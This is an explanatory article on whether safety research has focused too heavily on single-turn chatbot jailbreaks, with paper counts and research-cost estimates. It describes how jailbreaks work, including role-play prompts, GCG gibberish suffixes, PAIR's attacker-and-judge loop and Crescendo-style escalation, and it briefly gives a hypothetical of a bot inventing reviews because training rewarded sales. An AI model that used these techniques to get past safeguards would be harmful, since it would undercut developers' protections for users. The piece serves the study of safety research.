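# Has language model safety research spent too much effort on single-turn chatbot jailbreaks?

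## What is a single-turn jailbreak, and what is the complaint about studying it?

A single-turn jailbreak is one message from a chatbot user that makes the model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The model is a large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Safety researchers worry that people could misuse such a model, that outsiders could hijack it, and that it could cause harm without anyone attacking it. Jailbreaks are a form of misuse, and researchers have published many papers on them since 2023. Some researchers, including some who write jailbreak papers, think the subject has had more attention than it deserves.

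### Refusal training and where it breaks

A model trained only to predict text will continue almost anything, including a request for dangerous instructions. Developers therefore train it further, on sample answers and on scores for its own answers. Part of this is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests its developer considers harmful. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that refusal training usually teaches a model to judge the user's request and either comply fully or decline outright.

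Such a decision depends heavily on how the request sounds. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question, about igniting a material common in fireworks, in two wordings. The model fully answered the dry version, which sounded like an exercise, and refused the one that sounded slightly more like a plan.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and later papers still start from them. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a message can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction. The second is "mismatched generalization". A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so it can understand a request in an unusual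 format without having learned to refuse requests in that format.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on both ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. At least one attack worked on each of 32 requests from the developers' own red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. They concluded that bigger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives would remain and a more capable model would understand more formats that its safety training did not cover. This is still a hypothesis, though a popular one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the specific reasons for failure "insufficiently understood".

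In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. They gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, and it produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced it to begin with an apology and the start of a refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%. Safety-trained models almost never gave harmful answers to these instructions, but when the researchers supplied enough of the opening of a harmful answer, the models continued it more than half the time.

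Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write sample answers do not write ones that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces enough of a harmful answer for training to penalise it. They tested small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run or alter, but their diagnosis has lasted. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as an established fact about current models, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traces over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour to as few as 5% of a network's neurons.

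OpenAI has partly moved away from training models to refuse. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues scored training answers for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and multiplied the two scores. A plainly unsafe answer scored zero however useful it was, while a general answer that left out the dangerous details could still score well. However, *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal training as the most common way to prevent harmful outputs.

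### Jailbreaks and how people make them

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about detective novels and trains it never to give away an ending. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the bot declines. Still wanting the answer, the reader asks for a short scene in which two librarians gossip about the last chapter, and the bot has one of them name the gardener as the murderer.

Wei and colleagues define the attack in much this way. When the model would refuse a request P, the attacker submits a modified request P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to P. The researchers sorted the outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and did not grade the answers for accuracy. The reader's attack would therefore count as a success even if the model was wrong to name the gardener.

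In the oldest kind of jailbreak, a person writes a prompt that asks the model to play a character who has no rules, or that sets the request inside a fiction. For *Do Anything Now*, a study named after the most famous of these characters, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, on Discord, on websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The 1,405 jailbreaks among them came from 803 user accounts, and the users behind 28 of those accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

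Shen and colleagues then tested the prompts on questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The five most effective prompts reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ASR is the share of attempted harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a word filter, a classifier or another language model. Across the six models in the study, jailbreaks worked most often on questions about political lobbying, followed by legal opinions.

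In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They applied to chatbots an idea long studied in image recognition, adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps its intended behaviour on inputs built to break it. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters, often one that looks like gibberish, to attach to a request. The search tries to raise the probability that the model opens its answer by agreeing to help, which is a sensible target if refusal training affects only the first few words of an answer.

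GCG needs access to a model's internals, so Zou and colleagues ran it on small open-weight models and then tried the resulting strings on commercial ones. They elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from the open-weight model Vicuna. Success rates on the commercial models reached 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. Zou and colleagues suspected that the attack worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. They also looked for a single string that would work for many requests. This was an early automated attempt at a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

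In the remaining kind, another language model writes the prompts. The usual example is PAIR, which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the general method in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. An attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them and a judge scores the answers. The attacker can then use the score to revise its prompt, without human help or access to the target's internals.

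PAIR counts as single-turn even though it may need several tries, because each try is a fresh message and the successful one works by itself. A multi-turn attack is spread over several messages in one conversation. NIST's example is Crescendo, in which the attacker begins with harmless-looking messages and builds up to the forbidden request.

### Neighbouring problems

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary, and the model produces something its developer wanted it to withhold. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, agentic misuse and misalignment, which differ in who the adversary is or what goes wrong.

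If the publisher gives its chatbot a browser and an email account, the chatbot becomes an agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps. A user who has it post fake reviews of a rival's books commits agentic misuse. The user is still the adversary, but the harm comes from what the agent does rather than from any text the user reads.

Or suppose an honest reader asks the bot to summarise a web page in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to forward the reader's email. This is prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads. NIST points out that the person harmed is often the user. If nobody is attacking the bot but it starts inventing glowing reviews because its training rewarded sales, the problem is misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or uses means its developer did not intend.

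These categories overlap in practice. A user may need a jailbreak before the agent will post the fake reviews, and planted instructions can use jailbreak techniques. The terms overlap too, since NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for attacks by the user.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate misuse from misalignment for this reason in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. A developer can protect against hostile users with safeguards such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account checks and bans. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better oversight during training, followed by monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Some monitoring tools could serve both purposes, but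 hardening a chatbot against its users may do little to stop a model from causing harm unprompted.

### The complaint

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to look instead of where the thing you want is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp, though he dropped them elsewhere, because the light is better there. Critics suspect that researchers focus on single-turn jailbreaks because they are easy to study.

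Ivan Evtimov, who works in this field himself, made a version of this case on 19 July 2025 in an invited talk at *DIG-BUGS*, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). InfoconDB's *Ivan Evtimov*, an undated biography, describes him as a red-teaming research scientist at Meta who led that work for the Llama 3 model. ML Anthology's *Evtimov, Ivan* lists a paper on optimised jailbreaks among his publications.

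In the abstract of the ICML talk *How (not) to hack AI?*, Evtimov accepts that studying worst-case attackers with advanced optimisation methods "has its place", but objects that this work has taken over a "disproportionate part of the literature" without enough thought about whether the jailbreaks it finds bear on real safety problems. In particular, Evtimov says that researchers mostly ignored attackers who work through a conversation, and that success rates often reflect the industry's move away from stern refusals more than any real breach. Evtimov sees more urgent privacy and security problems in agents.

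This is a useful judgement from a practitioner, but Evtimov gives no count to support "disproportionate". The criticism is also limited to optimised attacks of the GCG type, which are only some of the single-turn jailbreaks. Evtimov also had a stake in the alternatives, as a co-author of *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*. In that paper, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025) had objected that most automated attacks do not resemble the way ordinary users exploit a conversation, and offered their own tool.

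The broader complaint contains three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The simplest claim is that jailbreaks take up a large share of safety research. Counting papers would test this, as long as the total is clearly defined, because the same jailbreak papers make up a bigger share of research on attacking language models than of everything people classify as AI safety. A count of papers is also an imperfect measure of effort, since one paper may take a few weeks and another a year, and much of what AI companies do never becomes a paper.

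Critics also claim that researchers study these jailbreaks so much because the work is easy, not because it is important. There is decent evidence that it is easy. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini observes that anyone who can train a model can attack it with the same mathematics, which is not true of ordinary software. In *Claudini*, an AI agent developed new attack algorithms from older ones such as GCG. Against an open safety model, the new algorithms succeeded up to 40% of the time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with at most 10% for existing algorithms. According to the project, this kind of research suits automation because it provides so much numerical feedback.

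None of that shows why researchers chose the subject, because a problem can be both easy to study and important. If equally serious problems that were harder to study drew far fewer papers, or if researchers moved to agents as soon as someone published a convenient benchmark for them, that would suggest ease was the main reason. If AI companies and governments were asking for jailbreak tests in 2023, when most people used these models through chatbots, that would suggest importance was a reason too.

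The last claim is that further jailbreak papers add little compared with work on other risks. The security researcher Javier Rando has taken a similar position in a blog post. This claim could be true even if early papers, such as the one by Wei and colleagues, were well worth reading in 2023. Assessing it requires evidence on whether recent jailbreak papers have found new causes of failure or led to safeguards that held, and on what similar effort has revealed about long conversations, agents and misaligned models. It also matters whether the people who write jailbreak papers could have done that other work. A student with a small computing budget can test a chatbot's refusals but may have no way to study how a company trains its largest model, so research on misalignment would not necessarily gain if that student gave up jailbreaks.

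## How much safety research is about jailbreaks?

Counting papers gives a partial answer. In 2026, two groups used language models to sort papers from leading machine learning conferences by topic. In both counts, about a quarter of the safety papers were about attacks on models or resistance to them. Neither group counted single-turn jailbreaks separately, but a rough estimate is between a twelfth and a sixth of the safety papers. That is a large share for one kind of attack, but much smaller than the share for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

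### Two counts of conference papers

The larger count comes from *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Oduro (2026), who argue that safety research ignores harm to Black communities. Jailbreaks were incidental to their argument, so they had little reason to overcount or undercount jailbreak research.

The study covered 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, including the three leading general ones (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR), and the other three cover ethics and society. A language model from the DeepSeek family used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers that treated safety as a side issue, which left 2,182 safety papers (about 3% of the total), and gave each of these one main topic from a list of 19.

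Silva and Oduro defined safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Interpretability was the biggest topic, with 761 papers, followed by red-teaming with 422 and alignment training, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends, with 398. Adversarial robustness had 127 papers and safeguards had 124. Four topics close to the field's most serious concerns had 28 papers in total: scheming and deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do.

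The other count, the AI Safety Research Tracker, covers fewer conferences over a longer period. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the tracker. A DeepSeek model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. (NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place.) The model marked 2,328 papers as safety research and sorted them into 17 topics. Interpretability was again the largest topic, with 657 papers, and alignment training had 457.

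The share of work on attacks depends on how many of these topics go into it:

| Topics included | Silva and Oduro | AI Safety Research Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 422 papers (19%) | 286 papers (12%) |
| Red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 549 papers (25%) | 584 papers (25%) |
| Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards | 673 papers (31%) | 783 papers (34%) |
| Interpretability, for comparison | 761 papers (35%) | 657 papers (28%) |

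The two counts are not independent, so their agreement on 25% is weaker confirmation than it looks. They overlap on three conferences over six years, so many of the same papers are in both. Both also used DeepSeek models to sort papers into almost the same four classes from titles and abstracts alone. If those models tend to misclassify some kind of paper, both counts will contain the same error.

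The tracker has more than twice as many robustness papers as Silva and Oduro (first row), but only about two-thirds as many red-teaming papers. A paper that breaks a model's refusals to measure how fragile they are could reasonably go in either category, and the two groups seem to have classified such papers differently. The combined figure is therefore safer to use than the figure for either category.

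Silva and Oduro checked their labels by running samples of the papers through a second model, Google's Gemma. The two models agreed on a paper's broad group of topics 85% of the time. But red-teaming and adversarial robustness belong to the same group, so this check could not show whether the labels reliably distinguished the two.

The least reliable label was whether safety was central enough to a paper for it to stay in the count. The models' labels matched 85% of the time, but because most papers passed, many matches would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the authors then reviewed the 34 disagreements and sided with the original label in 29. Errors of this size probably don't change the ranking of the big topics, but a difference of two or three percentage points means little.

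### From attacks in general to single-turn jailbreaks

None of these percentages is the share of research on single-turn jailbreaks. Work on red-teaming, robustness or safeguards can instead concern prompt injection, long manipulative conversations or attempts to extract training data. Some jailbreak research is also counted under other topics, because each paper is assigned a single main topic. The work by Qi and colleagues on refusal training, for instance, could be classified as alignment training.

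For their survey of jailbreak methods, *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched academic databases for work from 2022 to August 2026. They found 271 candidate studies or methods on attacks and 88 on defences, and after screening kept 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences. Their tables describe each attack, including whether it is single-turn or multi-turn.

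The tables have 124 entries, slightly more than the 116 attacks that Mia and colleagues report. Of the entries, 85 (69%) are labeled single-turn and 35 (28%) multi-turn. Of the other four, one works either way, one is "multi-step", and two tamper with a model's training.

Some of the labels are debatable. Mia and colleagues call PAIR multi-turn, along with TAP, a similar method that explores a branching tree of prompts, but both are single-turn in the sense used here. At least six of the "single-turn" entries depend on altering the model or its text-generation settings, so they are not really jailbreaks written by a user. Counting PAIR and TAP as single-turn and dropping those six leaves 81 single-turn attacks out of 118, which is still 69%.

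The share of single-turn attacks seems to be falling. Going by the years in the tables, they made up 36 of 48 entries in 2024 (75%), 37 of 55 in 2025 (67%) and 9 of 15 in 2026 (60%). But fifteen entries are too few to establish a trend, and the way the papers were found may have contributed to the apparent decline. Mia and colleagues searched specifically for attacks on agents, memory and tools, which would find more of the recent multi-turn work than a search for jailbreaks alone. If so, single-turn attacks may make up a larger share of the whole jailbreak literature than they do of these tables.

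Applying the 69% to the conference counts gives a rough estimate. If every red-teaming paper were about jailbreaks, single-turn jailbreak papers would make up about 13% of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count and 8% in the tracker's. Counting every robustness paper as jailbreak research too gives 17% in both. Adding safeguards papers would raise the figure to 21–23%, but that is hard to defend because filters and account checks rarely concern only single messages.

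Another estimate comes from the papers' methods, which Silva and Oduro recorded separately from their topics. They found that 21.4% of safety papers designed an attack. If 69% of those papers designed single-turn jailbreaks, they would make up about 15% of safety papers, which is within the range.

The true share could be lower than this estimate because many red-teaming papers are not about jailbreaks, or higher because some jailbreak papers appear under other headings. The 69% also covers only attack methods, and papers that explain, measure or defend against jailbreaks may divide differently. A figure between 8% and 17% is reasonable, but only as a rough estimate.

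### How the mix changed

These conferences accepted few safety papers before chatbots became popular. The tracker lists 26 in 2020, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The first two conferences of 2026 alone accepted 999. About nine-tenths of the tracker's safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals are a poor guide to earlier years.

The two counts differ for those years. According to Silva and Oduro, interpretability and related work made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

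A likely reason is that the two sources classified papers on image recognition differently. Image recognition was the main subject of robustness research before chatbots. Silva and Oduro instructed their model to classify robustness papers as reliability if they concerned narrow vision models, and as safety if they concerned language models or agents. The tracker also had a reliability class, but it may have counted more of the older work as safety. If so, the tracker's early robustness papers have little to do with jailbreaks. The difference involves few papers in any case, since the tracker has only 105 safety papers for those three years.

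Silva and Oduro also write that by 2025 most safety papers were about attacking or constraining models. The topic groups they are referring to grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. A critic of jailbreak research might too readily cite this growth as proof that jailbreaks have taken over the field.

These groups cover more than jailbreaks. One group, alignment training, accounts for 398 of the 1,206 papers across all six years, or a third. It includes refusal training but also many other ways of shaping a model's behaviour. The remaining papers include tests for dangerous capabilities and studies of scheming, which critics of jailbreak research generally want more of. The starting figure of 18% is also unreliable, because it represents only about six of the 34 safety papers from 2020.

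An older count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, during the first wave of jailbreak research. It draws on the companies' websites and a preprint server, so it isn't limited to papers accepted by conferences.

Of the 80 papers that met the criteria, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 were about interpretability, 10 (13%) were about robustness, and none were about controlling untrusted models. The robustness category includes more than jailbreaks. It covers any system given unfamiliar input, such as a driverless car faced with an odd-looking stop sign. Jailbreaks were therefore probably a minor part of what these companies published. The count is useful as history, but it ended before most of the growth in safety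 research.

### What a count of papers misses

The tracker's makers say that a large part of safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts rather than at conferences, and they describe their count as a picture of how safety fits into wider AI research, not of the whole safety field. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops and preprints, along with conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

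*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) excluded preprints for decent reasons. Preprints have not passed peer review, and including them risks counting a paper twice, because authors often post the same paper that they submit to a conference.

But the exclusion removes some of the best-known jailbreak research. The survey by Mia and colleagues lists GCG, the automated search for gibberish strings, only as a preprint. PAIR appeared at a specialist conference on secure machine learning, and Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreaks appeared at a computer security conference. Neither of the 2026 counts covers preprints or these conferences. Of the survey's 124 entries, 27 are preprints, even though Mia and colleagues preferred a published version when they could find one. Another seven appeared in security conferences or journals.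 More than a quarter of the attack methods would therefore be missing from both counts.

The counts also omit research on misaligned models, so they don't necessarily understate the share of research about jailbreaks. Control has nine papers in the tracker and two in Silva and Oduro's count, but the people who work on it may publish elsewhere. To find out which topic is undercounted more, someone would have to apply the same categories to preprints and forum posts, as the tracker's makers suggest.

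Unpublished work is even harder to account for. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay inside companies, because publishing the details of a defence could help attackers get past it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined research by five AI companies and six American universities. It found signs that published research had declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Its database contained only four papers on moderation and filtering, even though companies have widely deployed both. The people who run these safeguards probably know a good deal about jailbreaks that they have not published.

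A deeper objection is that the number of papers does not measure effort. Paper counts can also differ greatly from other measures of research, such as citations. Strauss and colleagues examined generative AI research of all kinds and divided credit among co-authors. They attributed 878 papers to Carnegie Mellon University and 64 to OpenAI, but OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each and Carnegie Mellon's averaged 19. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities, but only Google DeepMind also had more papers.

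Citations measure influence, so they don't measure effort either. The best measures would be hours of work and money spent, but none of these researchers recorded them. If jailbreak papers take less work than others, then 13% of the papers would represent less than 13% of the effort, and the complaint about wasted effort would be weaker than the paper count suggests. Critics themselves say there is so much jailbreak research because it takes little work.

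### What share would be right?

Even an exact figure would not show that the share is too high, because there is no agreement on what the share should be or what the total should include. Silva and Oduro count 422 red-teaming papers, which make up 19% of the safety research in their count but only 0.6% of everything the ten conferences accepted. Someone worried about AI misuse could conclude from the second percentage that the field barely studies it.

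The answer also depends heavily on the definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with minimal side effects, which would cover a lot of ordinary reliability work. Roytburg and Miller also used a broad definition, which included robustness and what they call safe exploration (ways for a system to learn by trial and error without doing damage).

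Silva and Oduro compared their own labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appeared in both datasets. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27% as safety and put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller's broader definition produced a safety total nearly three times as large for the same set of papers. If a broader definition tripled the total but left the number of red-teaming papers unchanged, red-teaming would fall from 19% of safety research to about 6%.

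People who have spent years on the subject disagree about how bad each risk is and how much another paper would help. This makes it hard to give each risk attention in proportion to the harm that more research could prevent, which would be a natural standard. The makers of the tracker considered scoring papers for their relevance to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but gave up because language models were poor at the task and human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. Delaney and colleagues warn that their count cannot identify good funding opportunities by itself, since a funder would also need to know how promising an approach is, whether it could do harm and who is well placed to pursue it.

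People who count papers find different things missing. Silva and Oduro find too little research on racial harm and few papers on the catastrophes that supposedly motivate the field. Strauss and colleagues want more research on AI products in everyday use, such as their effects in medicine and finance. Delaney and colleagues worry that researchers neglect how AI systems interact with each other, as well as deliberately built examples of misaligned models. A jailbreak researcher could probably list gaps too. Each complaint may be fair, but a low paper count cannot settle them all.

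Critics can compare topics directly instead of specifying an ideal share. Silva and Oduro count 15 red-teaming papers for every paper on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. In the tracker, which has 101 papers on those topics, the ratio is less than 3 to 1. Multiplying by the single-turn proportion lowers the ratios to about 10 to 1 and 2 to 1. All of these ratios favour the critics, but their size depends heavily on how the papers are sorted.

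The comparison also leaves out research that addresses misalignment under another name. Much interpretability work aims to reveal what a model is really doing, and scalable oversight, with 113 papers in Silva and Oduro's count, studies how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check. Adding both to the four neglected topics gives 902 papers, more than twice the number on red-teaming. This count is generous, since many interpretability papers are not about a particular risk, but counting only the 28 papers is at least as slanted in the other direction.

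## Why is a jailbreak paper cheap to produce?

Jailbreak papers take little work to produce, mainly because other people have already made most of what a paper requires. A researcher can download a list of harmful requests, a model to attack, the code for older attacks and a program that grades the answers. This helps explain why so many people can write such papers, but not why they choose this subject over others that take about as little work.

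### The steps of a typical paper

The researcher starts with requests that a chatbot should refuse. A common source is AdvBench, a list that Zou and colleagues published with GCG in 2023. They described it as 500 harmful instructions on themes such as abusive language, violence, misinformation and illegal activities. The version used later has 520. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced a variant of GCG called MAGIC, used AdvBench because earlier papers had used it. For some experiments it cut the list to 50 requests, again following earlier papers.

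The researcher next chooses a model. Small open-weight models such as Vicuna and Llama-2 run on a university's own graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for language models. Commercial models run on the company's computers, and the researcher pays to send them messages through a programming interface (API).

The researcher then needs an attack, often a modified version of an existing one, and a judge to decide whether it worked. An automatic judge saves a lot of reading. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts. The open-weight Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%, so the free judge did as well as the paid one.

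A jailbreak experiment produces a single number, the attack success rate (ASR). Zou and colleagues made it the main measure for AdvBench and counted an attack as successful if the model made any reasonable attempt to carry out the request. If a new attack has a higher ASR than earlier ones, the researcher has a result to report.

### What the experiment costs

If a researcher tries each of AdvBench's 520 requests 20 times, and each try uses 1,000 tokens for the message and answer together, the experiment uses 10.4 million tokens. API prices vary a lot between models, but the experiment would cost about $10 at $1 per million tokens and $104 at $10 per million.

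Real attacks can use fewer tokens than this or far more. Chao and colleagues measured how many tokens several attacks needed per request. The table multiplies their averages by the 520 requests in AdvBench and applies the same two illustrative prices.

| Attack and target | Tokens per request | Tokens for 520 requests | Cost at $1–$10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 13,000 | 6.8 million | $7–$68 |
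| Example above | 20,000 | 10.4 million | $10–$104 |
| Template refined by random search, on GPT-4 | 515,000 | 268 million | $268–$2,678 |
| GCG on Vicuna | 17 million | 8.8 billion | None (runs on the researcher's own GPUs) |

These estimates are low because Chao and colleagues cut answers off at 150 tokens, and because PAIR also has to run the model that writes its prompts. GCG made 256,000 queries per request. That many would be far too expensive to buy through an API, but GCG runs on open-weight models, so the researcher uses GPU time instead. Saving GPU time is a good reason to use 50 requests instead of 520.

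Grading the answers adds little to the cost. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* that grading about 12 million answers would cost up to $41,000 with GPT-4.1 or about $1,600 with GPT-5 mini. At those rates, grading the 10,400 answers in the example would cost about $36 or $1.40.

The same project shows how expensive jailbreak research can get. Shukla and colleagues tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models with a benchmark of 11,279 requests, to see whether a non-expert could learn which jailbreak to use. They put the computing at roughly 107,000 GPU-hours, or more than 12 years on a single GPU. At 2024 cloud prices of about $1.85 per GPU-hour for a long reservation of a common research chip, that would cost about $200,000. Even so, they left commercial models out of the main experiments because of the cost and chose a small open-weight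 judge partly to save money. A jailbreak paper costs less than a laptop only if it is minimal, with one new attack, a few models and a short list of requests.

### What other safety questions need

Some of the questions critics want researchers to study are hard to answer on that budget. For example, human testers can hold a conversation and change tactics as it goes, but if a tester spent 20 minutes on each AdvBench request, the list would take 173 hours, and wages alone would come to $5,200 at $30 an hour. The researcher would also have to recruit, train and look after the testers, who would spend their days trying to extract unpleasant material.

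To test an agent, researchers have to build a convincing inbox, website or file system for it to act in, and write a check for whether it did the harmful task or only talked about it. Each run then takes many steps, and every step uses tokens. Much of this work only has to be done once, however. After one group publishes a good environment, others can reuse it, as jailbreak researchers reuse AdvBench.

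Questions about how training produces bad behaviour may require training a model. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, measured how long this takes on university hardware. With the best settings they could find, Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, took 18 days to train from scratch on four A100 GPUs, in a machine that cost about $85,000. Pythia-6.9B, about the size of the smallest Llama-2, would take 170 days on the same GPUs. Both are tiny compared with a leading commercial model. Many experiments only need further training of an existing model, which costs much less, but almost no one outside a company can study what happens during its full training run.

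The last obstacle is lack of access, which more money can't fix. An outsider who wants to know how often people misuse a chatbot, or whether a model behaved oddly during training, needs the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what outside evaluators may need for high-stakes questions, including training data, logs, internal documents, the ability to retrain the model in their own way, and "helpful-only" models, versions without refusal training. Outsiders often get only the API, at the developer's discretion. Even then, they run into very low message limits and model updates that invalidate their earlier results.

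*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives two main reasons why companies are reluctant to grant deeper access to their models. Deeper access could leak trade secrets or help someone misuse the model, and arranging it safely takes staff time. The proposed remedies, such as technical limits on access, non-disclosure agreements and a dedicated contact person, may be worthwhile, but they are practical only for a few chosen evaluators. Jailbreak researchers can work without deeper access or these arrangements.

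### What academics have to work with

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. One complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU, and another said the waits grew much longer before conference deadlines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer.

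Khandelwal and colleagues' survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, so it may not represent academics in general. But a larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar picture. It examined about 5,900 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The papers that disclosed their hardware used a median of four GPUs. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because in 65 of 140 cases the author reported using more GPUs than the paper mentioned. Projects in the survey had a median of four contributors and took a median of 123 days.

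This may have changed since then, but there is little newer data. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer were still relying on the 2024 survey in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). They describe shared public resources that could help, including a pilot of a US national AI research resource that supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems. Allen and Taufer also worry that when promotion depends on grants, academics will study what is fundable instead of what they think matters most. They raise this as a concern for the field to investigate, and they are not writing about jailbreaks.

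AI companies now give some academics free access to their models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes for researchers, run by companies, universities and public bodies. Eight provide credits or user accounts, which suit projects that only send messages to a model but help much less with projects that need training records. Six of the ten did not state how long access lasts. Lavinda also describes winning an account for a 25-person research team and then asking the university for permission to use it, as its policy required. Eighteen days later, the only response was an automated ticket. This is one case at one university, but it illustrates that researchers can face delays unrelated to computing hardware.

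### Account bans and milder attacks

Researchers who test commercial models can also lose their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Reid Southen, a co-author, said in VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* that Midjourney had banned him three times, at a cost of nearly $300. Midjourney generates images, and Southen was investigating copyright, so the case shows how a company can react to criticism but provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

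Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules, and not to suspend their accounts for their research. Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, who were among those who signed the proposal, also worked on PAIR and JailbreakBench.

In their proposal, Longpre and colleagues argue that uncertainty about punishment gives researchers an incentive to work on less important risks. Researchers may prefer fairly benign attacks that only produce text to attacks that involve images or tools. Many also wait to see what others do without being punished, then copy it. If so, the early jailbreak papers supplied code and also showed newcomers which experiments were safe to run.

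This is plausible, but the evidence comes from informal discussion among the authors and their colleagues, not a survey. Fear of a ban would also partly discourage jailbreak research, since trying to jailbreak a commercial chatbot usually breaks the company's rules too. Researchers who fear a ban have the most reason to attack open-weight models, where they have no account to lose. That would push jailbreak research towards small, old models as much as it would push researchers towards jailbreaks.

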